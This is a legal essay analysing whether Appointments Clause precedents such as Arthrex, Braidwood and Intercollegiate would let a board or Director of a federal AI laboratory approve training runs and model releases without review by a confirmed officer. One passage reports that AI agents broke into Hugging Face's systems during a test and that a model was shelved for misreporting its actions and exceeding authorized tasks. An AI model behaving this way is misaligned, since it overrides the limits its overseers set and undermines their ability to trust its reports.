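Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined the main parts of his opinion. Thomas thought the judges were plainly inferior officers because both the Director and the Secretary ranked above them. He found it strange to require Senate confirmation for about 250 people near the bottom of the department's organizational chart. Roberts replied that under *Edmond*, having a higher-ranking officer above them was not enough to make the judges inferior officers. He thought an official several layers below the President who used executive power without any check was a bigger constitutional problem than one closer to the top.

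Besides relying on rank, Thomas argued that the Director had more control over the patent judges than either superior had over the Coast Guard judges, because the Director could choose who heard a case and then arrange a rehearing that covered anything the first panel had missed. Thomas wrote that *Edmond* had looked at all the forms of supervision together, while the majority considered only whether one official could reverse a decision alone. He also pointed out that only the Director could take the final step of canceling a patent. Roberts answered that this step was a duty that left the Director no discretion.

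Thomas's reading of *Edmond* is reasonable. *Edmond* called it "significant" that the officers could not make a final decision, but it did not say that an officer who could make one was always a principal officer. *Arthrex* gave the point much more weight. The majority's best argument was that a Director who changed the result by changing the panel could always say that the panel had decided, and so avoid responsibility.

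Thomas also cited historical examples. Under a law of 1793, if two people applied for a patent on the same invention, three arbitrators chosen by the Secretary of State or by the applicants made the final decision. A law of 1836 allowed a disappointed applicant to appeal to three examiners appointed by the Secretary of State, who could overrule the Senate-confirmed Commissioner. Roberts replied that these panels met to resolve a single question and then dissolved. Their members may not have been officers, and if they were, they held their power only temporarily, like the vice-consul in *Eaton*, whereas the patent judges held permanent posts.

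Congress might try to use this distinction by having the Secretary appoint a new panel for each release. But a laboratory that releases models regularly would need panels often, and if the same experts kept serving on them, a court could easily conclude that they held a continuing office.

Thomas also objected that the majority had invented a category of power. He wrote that the Appointments Clause distinguishes between kinds of officer but does not mention "inferior-officer power" or "principal-officer power". In his view, if the Secretary's appointment of the judges was valid, as the Court seemed to accept, there was no violation to correct. Roberts thought *Edmond* required courts to ask how much power an officer exercises without a superior's control, because the Clause protects accountability through a chain of command.

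Thomas then asked how far the new rule would reach. He asked whether a prosecutor could offer a plea deal, or an FBI agent use deadly force in an emergency, without a principal officer's approval. He asked whether final decisions would be invalid if an inferior officer made them while temporarily filling a vacant post. He also asked whether an officer who did mostly routine work but made a few final decisions would be properly appointed for four days of the week and improperly appointed for the fifth.

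The majority answered briefly that *Eaton* largely dealt with temporary service. On plea deals and police force, Roberts said only that many decisions do not bind the executive branch and that the Court was not ruling on supervision outside adjudication. He did not explain why a plea deal would be treated differently from a patent decision, and as Thomas noted, this raised more questions than it settled.

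Deadly force is a difficult case for anyone who wants to apply *Arthrex* to AI. A shooting is irreversible and a fairly junior official decides on it, yet nobody thinks the Senate must confirm every FBI agent. One possible distinction is that the agent has no time to ask a superior, but nothing in the law forbids a superior who is present from ordering the agent not to shoot. In *Arthrex*, the patent statute barred the Director from reviewing the patent judges' decisions. On this view, which the Court did not spell out, the defect was that legal bar, and a mere lack of time for review is a different problem. A board that spends weeks considering whether to release a model could not argue that a superior had no time to review its decision.

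In a final part that no other Justice joined, Thomas suggested that the Court might someday reconsider the *Edmond* test. He described three views of inferior officers from the founding period. One counted nearly every executive officer below the President as inferior, and another counted everyone except the heads of departments. Members of a board under a Secretary would be inferior officers on either view. The narrowest view drew on the remark by James Madison that Scalia had cited in *Morrison*, and required Senate confirmation for "superior officers" as well as department heads. Thomas thought the patent judges were not superior officers because nobody worked under them, but the members of a release board that directed the laboratory's staff might be.

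Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority that the scheme was unconstitutional, but would have set aside the decision against Arthrex and left Congress to choose a new structure. Breyer, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, wanted courts to give Congress more freedom to design offices, especially where the work was technical and Congress had good reasons to keep politics out of it. He added that people could not easily foresee what tasks future technology would create for the government.

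### How the Court cured the defect

The Court left the judges' job protection in place but let the Director review their decisions and issue his own. Roberts and three other Justices held that the rule reserving rehearings to the Board was unenforceable against the Director. Breyer and two other Justices thought there was no violation but agreed that this was the right remedy if there was one, so it had seven votes. Roberts did not decide whether the Federal Circuit's solution, making the judges removable at will, would also have worked, but he thought review by the Director better suited the structure of the office and the judges' duties. The Acting Director then had to decide whether to rehear the case, and Arthrex did not get a new panel of judges. As Quillin wrote on SCOTUSblog, the ruling did not overturn earlier panels' decisions but let litigants ask the Director for review.

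### The expert board in arrangement A

The release board in arrangement A has the features that made the patent scheme unconstitutional. The Secretary appoints its members and can dismiss them only for cause, and nobody in the executive branch can review their decisions. The laboratory's staff would also have to carry out those decisions, just as the Director had to publish the certificate. If the board approved an open-weights release over the Secretary's objection, the Secretary's department would have to publish the weights.

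In some respects the Secretary would have less control than the Director had. The Director chose the judges for each case, set their pay and could issue guidance on how to apply the law. Arrangement A gives the Secretary no comparable powers. A patent the judges ruled against also stayed in force until the appeals were over, while a model could be public on the day of the vote.

Congress could strengthen the government's case by adding some of the missing tools, such as the power for the Secretary to write binding safety standards or to choose which board members considered which model. Setting standards would be a real form of direction, and more open than stacking a panel. But the main defect would remain if the board had the last word on whether a particular model met the standards. The Secretary would then be in much the same position as the Director, who could make rules in advance but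 could not correct how they were applied.

The comparison is weaker on the kind of decision involved. *Arthrex* was a dispute between two companies over a legal right, and the judges had to decide it on the evidence the parties gave them. A release has no opposing parties, and the board would consider safety tests, national security and the benefits of wider access, with no rule of law necessarily dictating the answer. A lawyer defending the board would quote the Court's statement that it was not ruling on supervision outside adjudication. The lawyer could add that the patent judges took legal rights away from a patent owner, whereas publishing a model does not cancel anyone's rights.

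This argument would probably fail. The Court required review by a confirmed officer even for people who decide disputes, who have the best claim to independence from politicians because the parties are entitled to a fair hearing. A decision to release a frontier model is closer to making policy, where the case for control by elected officials is stronger. Breyer's concern about protecting technical judgments from politics would apply to some of the board's work, such as interpreting test results, but only three Justices joined that opinion, and Breyer has since left the Court.

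Some of the other evidence also concerns decisions unlike the patent disputes in *Arthrex*. Roberts cited an early law under which revenue officials issued liquor licenses subject to the Treasury's "control and direction". Licensing liquor sales is more like approving a model's release than like holding a trial. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Royalty Judges, who set the rates for using musical works, were principal officers. The Congressional Research Service explained that their superior, the Librarian of Congress, could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and that another official could correct their legal errors but had little control over the rates. Setting rates involves broad discretion, as a release decision would, but the ruling does not bind the Supreme Court.

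*Braidwood* supports the same conclusion. The medical panel did not decide disputes, yet the Supreme Court asked whether its members could make a binding final decision against the Secretary's wishes. Sotomayor and Kagan, who had dissented in *Arthrex*, joined that opinion. The Court also said that this question had taken on "particular importance" for officers who decide cases, which suggests that other kinds of supervision might sometimes be enough for other officers. That possibility would do little to help the board in arrangement A, because the Secretary could neither reverse its votes nor dismiss its members at will.

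The remark about decisions that do not bind the executive branch would not help the board either, at least for releases, because once the board had voted to publish a model's weights, the laboratory would have to publish them.

As written, arrangement A would probably violate the Appointments Clause. This is an inference from *Arthrex* and from *Braidwood*, which later used the same reasoning, because no court has applied the rule to a board that runs a government program instead of deciding cases.

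Getting a court to rule that way might be difficult. Arthrex had lost a patent, so it could clearly challenge the officials who took it away. Someone who objected to a release would have to show a concrete injury of their own, and many harms from a model would be hard to trace or would appear only later. The remedy in *Arthrex* also worked because the Director could still reverse the decision. If the board had already published a model's weights, sending the matter back to the Secretary could not undo the release, though a ruling could still change how the laboratory approved its next model.

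If a challenge succeeded, the court might cure the defect as the Supreme Court did in *Arthrex*, by refusing to enforce the ban on review and letting the Secretary overrule the board. That would be easier if the statute had given the laboratory's powers to the Secretary, as the patent statute gave the office's powers to the Director. If Congress had given those powers directly to the board, a court would have more trouble deciding what Congress would have wanted, and Gorsuch's objection that judges should not make such choices would be stronger.

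Congress could avoid the uncertainty by writing the Secretary's review into the statute. The Appointments Clause would not necessarily require it to give up the expert members' job protection. *Braidwood* describes *Arthrex* as allowing an officer who decides cases to be inferior, even if the officer cannot be dismissed at will, when a superior can review the decisions. If courts extended that reasoning to releases, the Clause would permit a statute under which the Secretary could overrule the members but not dismiss them for unwelcome advice. Whether Congress may protect them from dismissal in this way is a separate constitutional question.

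## Whether power to dismiss is enough control

In arrangement A, the Secretary can neither overrule the expert board nor dismiss its members at will. In arrangement B, the Secretary can dismiss the Director at will, but the Director's approvals take effect at once. The Supreme Court has relied on the power to dismiss in several appointments cases but has avoided deciding whether that power alone is enough control, most recently in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025).

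### Why courts treat dismissal as supervision

An officer whom a superior can dismiss at will has a strong reason to do what the superior wants. In *Braidwood* the Supreme Court repeated an earlier case's observation that officers must fear and obey whoever can remove them, even if someone else appointed them. So a Director who wants to keep the job will find out what the Secretary thinks before approving anything controversial. The Secretary could also dismiss a Director for poor judgment, even if the Director had broken no rule.

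Congress let the first department heads hire and dismiss their clerks as they saw fit, and in *Ex parte Hennen* (1839) the Court described those clerks as inferior officers. Under *Hennen*, a department head who can appoint an officer can also dismiss that officer at will, unless Congress provides otherwise. If the laboratory's statute let the Secretary appoint the Director and did not mention dismissal, the Secretary could dismiss the Director for any reason.

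Congress must use very clear language to change this default. Calling the laboratory "independent" would not be enough. In *Braidwood*, the Court rejected the challengers' argument that this word protected the medical panel's members from dismissal, as it had rejected a similar argument about the Federal Housing Finance Agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

### The accounting board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to regulate the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the Board's five members and could remove them only for good cause. The President was thought to need good cause to remove the commissioners. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held that these two layers of protection left the President too little control, and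 it struck down the Board members' protection.

The challengers had also argued that the Board's members were principal officers. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court's work, recounts that the Court rejected this claim. Once the members lost their protection from removal, the Commission could dismiss them at will, and the Court had "no hesitation" in calling them inferior officers. The Board could still take significant enforcement action largely without the Commission's involvement, and the Commission could not order it to start an investigation.

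The case only partly helps the government defend arrangement B. The Commission also approved the Board's rules and could review its penalties, and the Court mentioned this oversight alongside the power to dismiss. The Secretary has no comparable power to review a release in arrangement B.

### The copyright royalty judges

Two years later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the same remedy to officers whose most important decisions no superior could reverse. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion in *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012) concerned three Copyright Royalty Judges, whom the Librarian of Congress appointed for staggered six-year terms. These judges set the price for playing recorded music when copyright owners and music services could not agree on one. Intercollegiate, an association of school and college webcasters,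 objected to a flat annual fee of $500 per station and wanted different terms for its smaller members.

The statute gave the judges "full independence" in setting rates. The Register of Copyrights, who worked under the Librarian, could correct legal errors but had little influence over the final rate because the law allowed a wide range of rates. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, had raised the appointment problem in his concurrence in *SoundExchange, Inc. v. Librarian of Congress* (2009). He noted that the government's lawyer had agreed that neither the Librarian nor the Register could change a rate.

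Williams found that the judges were principal officers as the law stood, so he struck down the limits on dismissing them and left the rest of the scheme in place. Williams was "confident" that the judges were inferior officers once the Librarian could dismiss them at will. The court canceled the rates that Intercollegiate had challenged, because the judges had set them while their appointments were invalid.

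The judges' decisions stayed unreviewable within the executive branch. Williams accepted that the Librarian still could not reverse a rate directly, but he thought the threat of dismissal and the Librarian's ability to give advice through the Register were enough control. Six years later, the D.C. Circuit (2018) still described the authority to set rates as belonging to the judges.

*Intercollegiate* is the best precedent for arrangement B, because the court treated officers as inferior even though no superior could overrule them. But it was decided nine years before *Arthrex*, which put much more weight on a superior's power to reverse a decision and left open whether at-will dismissal would have cured the defect.

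The royalty judges also worked slowly. The proceeding over Intercollegiate's fees began in 2008 and ended in 2011, so a Librarian with the power to dismiss could have replaced the judges long before they finished. Their mistakes were also fairly easy to correct, because the statute let the appeals court order repayment of excess fees. No court could order the return of every copy of a model's weights.

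### The medical panel

The Supreme Court explained most fully in *Braidwood* how the power to dismiss can make someone an inferior officer. The case concerned the members of the Preventive Services Task Force, who serve staggered four-year terms. They choose a medical service to study, review the evidence, draft a recommendation, take public comments and vote on a grade. They have given the binding grades, A and B, to more than 40 services, including statins and nicotine patches.

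Braidwood Management, which runs a health and wellness center and insures about 70 employees, sued along with several individuals and small businesses. It wanted to exclude certain drugs from its plan and charge employees part of the cost of other services. The lower courts accepted that the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss the panel's members at will but still found that the members were principal officers.

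The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit relied on a provision requiring the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure." It reasoned that a political appointee could not supervise people Congress had described this way. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Kavanaugh, now a Justice, wrote the opinion and found that the Secretary had two kinds of control.

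Kavanaugh first concluded that the power to dismiss members let the Secretary stop any recommendation he opposed. The Affordable Care Act requires the Secretary to set an interval of at least one year before a grade of A or B binds insurers. During that time the Secretary can ask the members to reconsider it. If they refuse, he can dismiss them, appoint replacements and ask the new panel to withdraw the grade.

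The Secretary could also block a grade without dismissing anyone. Kavanaugh based this on several general provisions. One placed the Public Health Service, which he found included the Task Force, under the Secretary's "supervision and direction". Another let the Secretary perform all of the Service's functions. A third let the Secretary make regulations to carry out the insurance requirements. Insurers had to cover only services whose grades were "in effect", so the Secretary could order that a grade not take effect, or require by regulation that he approve each grade before it did. The department already had a regulation of this kind for vaccine recommendations.

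The provision on independence did not change this result. Kavanaugh thought it mainly meant that members should not act as agents of the universities, hospitals and professional associations they came from. Even if it also gave them some protection from the Secretary, that protection would cover only their work on a recommendation, and the Secretary could still block the recommendation itself.

### What *Braidwood* left undecided

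Kavanaugh wrote that an officer whom a principal officer can dismiss at will "typically qualifies as an inferior officer." He then turned to the Secretary's power of review "regardless of whether" the power to dismiss "suffices on its own", so the Court left that question open. "Typically" implies that there may be exceptions, but the Court had no reason to look for one because the Secretary had both powers.

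Kavanaugh's explanation of how dismissal could stop a recommendation depended on the one-year interval. He wrote that the Secretary had "plenty of time" to replace members who refused to change their minds. If a grade had bound insurers on the day of the vote, dismissing the members would have punished them without stopping the grade from taking effect. A new panel could have changed the grade later, but insurers would have had to comply in the meantime.

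The panel also takes public comments on each draft, so the Secretary can learn of a grade he opposes well before the members vote on it. Arrangement B, by contrast, does not require the Director to publish a draft decision or tell the Secretary that a release is coming.

### Blocking a decision and compelling one

Braidwood Management also argued that the panel's members could not be inferior officers because the Secretary could not make them give a service an A or B. Kavanaugh suggested that the Secretary could sometimes get that rating by replacing members who refused to give it. But he held that the Secretary did not need this power, because a superior must be able to stop a subordinate from using government power but need not be able to compel its use.

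He gave two reasons. First, when the panel declines to give an A or B, the government does not regulate anyone and insurers may choose whether to cover the service, so there is less danger of an officer using significant power without supervision. Second, the Court had treated the accounting board's members, the Coast Guard judges and the patent judges as inferior officers in earlier cases, even though the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make the board open an investigation and nobody could order the judges to reach a particular initial decision.

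By this reasoning, the Director of a federal AI laboratory could be an inferior officer even if the Secretary could not order a release. Suppose the Secretary wanted to publish the weights of a medical model and the Director refused because of a safety problem. The refusal might deprive hospitals of a useful tool, but it would not restrict what they or private developers could do. Congress could therefore let the Director veto a release without creating the problem in *Arthrex*, as long as the Secretary could also block a release that the Director favored. The same would apply to a refusal to start a training run.

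The answer would be less clear if the Director also licensed private companies' models. Refusing a license would stop a company from doing something it wanted to do, so Kavanaugh's first reason would not apply. A court might then want the Secretary to be able to reverse the refusal as well as dismiss the Director.

A different difficulty would arise if an official refused to shut down a service that was already running. The purpose of a shutdown order is to stop the government from continuing to do something, although it looks like compelling an affirmative act. A court would probably treat the order as a form of blocking and expect the Secretary to have the power to issue it. *Braidwood* did not address this question because the Secretary could intervene before the panel's grades took effect.

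In arrangement B, the power to dismiss works best when the Director refuses to release a model, which is where the law requires the least control. The Secretary can appoint a new Director who will release it, and usually little is lost except time. But a new Director cannot take back weights that the old one has already published.

### The dissent and the Cato criticism

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, would have sent *Braidwood* back to the Fifth Circuit to decide first whether Congress had given the Secretary the power to appoint the panel's members. If he had to answer it himself, he would have said no. The statute let the director of an agency within the department "convene" the panel, and Thomas pointed out that the President may convene Congress but does not choose its members. The majority relied on a 1966 reorganization plan to transfer the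 director's power to the Secretary, but Thomas argued that the plan could not transfer a power that did not yet exist.

Thomas thought this mistake undermined the majority's findings about control, because if the Secretary could not appoint the members, he could not dismiss them under the default rule either. Thomas also denied that the Secretary could review their grades. In his view, the panel was not part of the Public Health Service, and the one-year interval only let the Secretary decide when insurers had to comply. He noted that the agency supporting the panel had stated on its website that the panel's work did not need the department's approval. Kavanaugh answered that the panel was part of the Public Health Service because the Service convened, selected, supervised and supported it.

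Thomas accepted that courts should ask whether a superior can dismiss an officer at will and review or direct the officer's work, but he disagreed about whether the Secretary had those powers. So his opinion is weak evidence of how the three dissenters would judge a Director whom the Secretary clearly could dismiss.

Thomas also criticized how the majority found the power of review. He argued that once it had decided that the Secretary appointed the members, it had a reason to read vague statutes as giving him control, because the scheme would otherwise be unconstitutional. This description is fair, since Kavanaugh acknowledged that if the independence provision were ambiguous, he would choose the interpretation that avoided a constitutional violation. A court could use the same method to find that the Secretary may give binding orders to the Director of a federal AI laboratory, even if Congress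 had not clearly granted that power.

Thomas Berry and Charles Brandt (2025), in the Cato Institute's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, criticized the decision on similar grounds. They accused the majority of five errors, all about whether Congress had given the Secretary the power to appoint. The most serious was its failure to mention *United States v. Smith* (1888), although the Court had asked the parties to discuss that case. *Smith* involved a customs clerk charged with taking public money. The government argued that several general laws, read together, let the Secretary of the Treasury appoint him, but the Court refused to infer the power from them.

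Berry and Brandt admitted that the two cases could be distinguished, because the 1966 plan transferred functions to the Secretary, while the law in *Smith* only let the Secretary superintend the customs service. They preferred the approach of *United States v. Janssen* (2014), in which the highest military appeals court held that the Secretary of Defense could not appoint an appellate military judge under general laws about employing staff. *Edmond* had upheld the Secretary of Transportation's appointments because the law expressly let him "appoint" officers. If Congress placed the AI laboratory in the Department of Defense without saying who appoints the Director, *Janssen* would be a serious obstacle to an appointment by the Secretary.

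Their criticism does not affect the main question in arrangement B, because the laboratory's statute expressly lets the Secretary appoint the Director. They did not argue that the power to dismiss is a poor form of supervision.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* adds

A year after *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court gave the power to dismiss even more weight in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), ruling six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld that protection, but left open possible exceptions such as the Federal Reserve. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and thought the ruling could reach far below the heads of agencies.

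*Slaughter* supports arrangement B's use of at-will dismissal to keep the Director answerable to the Secretary and the President. It also makes it harder to defend job protection for officials who approve training or release. But the case was about who may dismiss officers, and it did not decide whether the power to dismiss an officer is enough to make that officer inferior.

### The Director in arrangement B

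The government could make a strong case that the Director is an inferior officer. The Senate-confirmed Secretary can dismiss the Director at will, and Braidwood Management could not name anyone in that position whom a court had treated as a principal officer. In *Intercollegiate*, the power to dismiss was enough to make judges inferior officers even though no superior could reverse the rates they set. The government could also argue that the patent judges in *Arthrex* had job protection and that the Court limited its ruling to adjudication.

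The government could also argue that the Secretary can act before a release happens. The Secretary could forbid the Director to publish weights without written permission, and dismiss a Director who disagreed with the policy. If the Secretary learned that the Director was planning a dangerous release, she could dismiss him the same day. A lawyer defending arrangement B would say that this is real supervision, and that the Appointments Clause does not guarantee that every subordinate will obey.

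A challenger would answer that the Director can make a final decision for the United States before any confirmed officer can stop it. *Edmond* and *Arthrex* both treated the lack of that power as important to inferior status. Dismissing a Director who has just published a model would leave that decision in force, just as dismissing a patent judge would have left the judge's ruling in force. In *Braidwood* the Secretary could use dismissal to block a decision because he had a year to do so, but the Secretary in arrangement B might have no time.

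The threat of dismissal is also less reliable when one decision can cause permanent harm. A royalty judge or an accounting regulator makes many decisions, so a superior who dislikes the early ones can replace the officer before there are more. But replacing a Director who has already published a dangerous model would not undo the harm. A Director who believed the model should be public, or who planned to leave anyway, might not care about being dismissed.

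Whether the Director is an inferior officer would depend largely on how a court read the laboratory's statute. Arrangement B has no step at which the Secretary reviews an approval, but it does not forbid the Secretary to give the Director orders in advance. If the department's general laws put the laboratory under the Secretary's supervision and direction, a court could follow *Braidwood* and find that the Secretary may require the Director to get permission for every release. The Director would then have no legal power to make a final decision against the Secretary's wishes, and would very probably be an inferior officer.

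The challenger would reply that Congress gave the decision to the Director and made it effective at once, so the Secretary has no part in it. On that interpretation, the Secretary could punish the Director for a release but could not lawfully forbid it. A court that wanted to avoid striking down the statute would probably interpret it to let the Secretary forbid a release, unless Congress had clearly ruled that out.

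If Congress had barred the Secretary from reviewing the Director's decisions, the result would be uncertain. Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought that even the patent judges were inferior officers, so they would have less reason to object to a Director who serves at the Secretary's pleasure. The government would need two more votes, and Kavanaugh's statement about what "typically" makes an officer inferior suggests that he might provide one. But he and the other four Justices in the *Arthrex* majority, all still on the Court when it decided *Braidwood*, wanted a confirmed officer to be responsible for each decision.

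The government would have its best chance with a training run or a controlled release, because the Secretary could replace the Director with someone willing to halt the run or close the service. For an open-weights release, the reasoning in *Arthrex* and *Braidwood* favors the challenger, because dismissal would be the Secretary's only control and would come too late to affect the decision.

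## Which training and release decisions the rule reaches

The Director of the Federal AI Laboratory would make several kinds of decisions, and courts might not treat them alike. The patent judges' decisions in *Arthrex* bound the executive branch and took away a private company's legal rights. Starting a training run does not obviously do either. Publishing a model's weights binds the executive branch much more clearly than it takes away a private party's legal rights.

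Three questions help sort these decisions: whether the decision commits the executive branch, so that no confirmed officer is free to choose differently afterward; whether it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the government; and whether it can be undone. No court has made reversibility a test under the Appointments Clause, but the Supreme Court's reasoning about dismissal in *Braidwood* depended on the Secretary having time to intervene.

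### What OpenAI decided in 2026

OpenAI made most of these kinds of decision in August and September 2026. During a cybersecurity test that summer, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model's weights based on its scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

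In the same post, OpenAI announced a restricted release of its model GPT-6 Astra, which it had concluded could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to make the model available soon but to limit its advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first. Others doing defensive work would get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

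At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

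Neither of OpenAI's posts names the person who made these decisions. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but does not identify who made the final decision. OpenAI's written procedure, the *Preparedness Framework*, is clearer about roles. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also leaves the final decision to the leadership. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance that still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

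Lower-level staff can stop work in an emergency. If OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

A federal laboratory that copied this structure could probably hire the advisory group's members as employees. Whoever filled the role of OpenAI's leadership would have to be an officer, unless running the laboratory did not count as exercising governmental power.

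### The argument that a laboratory is a business

A government lawyer might argue that the Appointments Clause does not apply because the Director is not an officer. The laboratory would train models and sell access to them, much as OpenAI does, and would not tax, arrest or fine anyone.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) gives this argument some support. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, described governmental authority as power to "bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit." It accepted that some management of government property may be "proprietary" instead, meaning the government acts as any owner would. In 1822, for example, Maine's highest court advised that an agent who looked after timber on public land did not hold an office. In *Springer v. Philippine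 Islands* (1928), the US Supreme Court described voting government-owned shares as proprietary. Since a model's weights would also be government property, the lawyer could compare the Director to the timber agent.

The comparison is weak. The timber agent worked under the governor's regulations, while the Director would decide what to do with the property. In *Springer*, the Court gave no weight to the distinction between governmental and business functions in a dispute about the separation of powers. The Office of Legal Counsel also treated many businesslike tasks as governmental, including making government contracts, spending public money and setting the terms on which the public may use government property, all of which the Director would do. In *United States v. Maurice* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall found that an "agent of fortifications", who bought supplies and made payments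 for Army construction, was an officer, although private builders do similar work.

The office revised its guidance in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), after the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers. Following *Lucia*, the office now uses a two-part test, under which an officer must hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. It explained that it had not meant its 2007 opinion to treat everyone who uses some governmental power as an officer, and that the importance of the person's functions matters.

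The revised guidance makes the business argument harder to use for the Director, whose functions would be important by any measure, but it supports treating the staff as employees. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that employees who only assist an officer do not need an officer's appointment if no statute or regulation gives them the officer's power. Its examples were ordinary federal agents and government lawyers who help conduct lawsuits. An engineer who launched a training run on the Director's instructions would therefore probably be an employee, as would on-call staff who paused one under the Director's emergency rules.

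Calling the laboratory a corporation would not change the result. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though its statute said it was not a government agency. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve governmental goals, and the government had kept permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors. The Office of Legal Counsel applies the same approach to the Appointments Clause. A developer that the government bought would be a harder case, because Congress would not have created it. But the Court has also considered "the practical reality of federal control and supervision", and a laboratory that needed a federal official's approval for its training runs and releases would be under close federal control.

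### The reply that control of AI is significant authority

The opposing argument is that control of a strategic technology is significant authority in itself. Deciding who may use a model like Astra affects the security of companies and governments around the world. In 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel counted military command and diplomacy as governmental functions even when they did not involve carrying out a statute. A challenger could argue that control of a model able to attack well-defended computer systems is also a governmental function.

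The office described these as functions that no private party would be authorized to perform, but private companies currently train and release frontier models, which weakens the comparison. The comparison would be stronger if Congress took over a developer because it considered the technology too dangerous to leave in private hands.

Practical importance alone does not bring a decision under the Appointments Clause. A government scientist may make a major discovery without having legal power over anyone. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission could investigate and gather information without properly appointed officers, but that it needed them to make rules, bring enforcement suits and decide who was eligible for public funds. Approving a release is closer to making rules than to gathering information.

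The business argument is therefore likely to fail for whoever has the final say. It could still affect how closely a confirmed officer must supervise that person, because *Arthrex* was limited to adjudication.

### The railway arbitrator

In 2016 the D.C. Circuit considered a final decision that was not an ordinary adjudication, in a case about Amtrak, whose passenger trains have a statutory right of way over freight trains. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write standards for matters such as punctuality. Freight railroads had to include the standards in their agreements with Amtrak "to the extent practicable", and failing to meet them could lead to an investigation by the Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator. If Amtrak and the Administration could not agree on the standards, either could ask the Board to appoint an arbitrator, whose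 decision would be binding.

The freight railroads argued that the Board could not validly appoint someone with that power. Judge Brown (2016), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, agreed. She found that the arbitrator would be an officer, because the arbitrator's decision would be final and would immediately affect what the railroads owed Amtrak. The government replied that the arbitrator would settle only one disagreement and so was at most an inferior officer. Brown thought this confused the amount of authority with the amount of supervision. Under *Edmond* only supervision mattered, and the law did not let the Board or anyone else review the arbitrator's decision. She concluded that the arbitrator would need Senate confirmation, though she admitted that this might seem "peculiar" for such a "banal" position.

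The decision helps anyone who wants to apply *Arthrex*'s reasoning to an AI laboratory, because the arbitrator would have settled a disagreement between two parts of the government by setting general standards, not by ruling on one company's claim. Brown quoted a question Justice Samuel Alito had asked when the case was before the Supreme Court a year earlier: "As to that 'binding' decision, who is the supervisor?" A challenger could ask the same about the expert board in arrangement A.

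The Supreme Court and federal courts outside the D.C. Circuit do not have to follow this precedent. *Separation of Powers*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, observed that courts had not found workable lines between the classes of officer. Brown did not discuss whether the arbitrator's position was continuing. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), the Supreme Court held that a merchant chosen to value goods in a single customs dispute was not an officer, and an arbitrator appointed for one disagreement looks similar. The laboratory's Director would hold a permanent post, so this doubt would not help the government.

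More importantly, the railway standards changed what private companies had to do, whereas publishing a model doesn't require anyone to do anything. The closest AI parallel would be a federal laboratory that also wrote binding safety standards for private developers, with nobody above it able to change them.

A federal laboratory that sold access to its models while setting rules for rival companies would also be open to a due process objection. Brown also held that the 2008 law violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because Amtrak had a duty to maximize its revenue and competed with freight railroads for track. She wrote that a body Congress creates may either compete in a market or regulate it, but not both. A government lawyer who called the laboratory a business to escape the Appointments Clause would strengthen the objection. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit fixed the railway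 law by removing the arbitration provision. As a result, according to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), Amtrak could no longer impose standards without the approval of a neutral federal agency.

### Training and internal use

Starting a training run spends public money and occupies computers that the laboratory could use for something else. But unless the statute prevents it, the Secretary can stop the run the next day, so the decision does not commit the executive branch in the way the patent judges' rulings did. Starting a run also leaves outsiders' legal rights and duties unchanged. Resuming a run, as OpenAI did on August 28, is legally much the same as starting one, and pausing a run commits the government to even less.

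The statute could change this. In arrangement A, the executive branch would have to continue a training run that its confirmed officer wanted to stop, even though anyone with access to the computers could physically switch them off.

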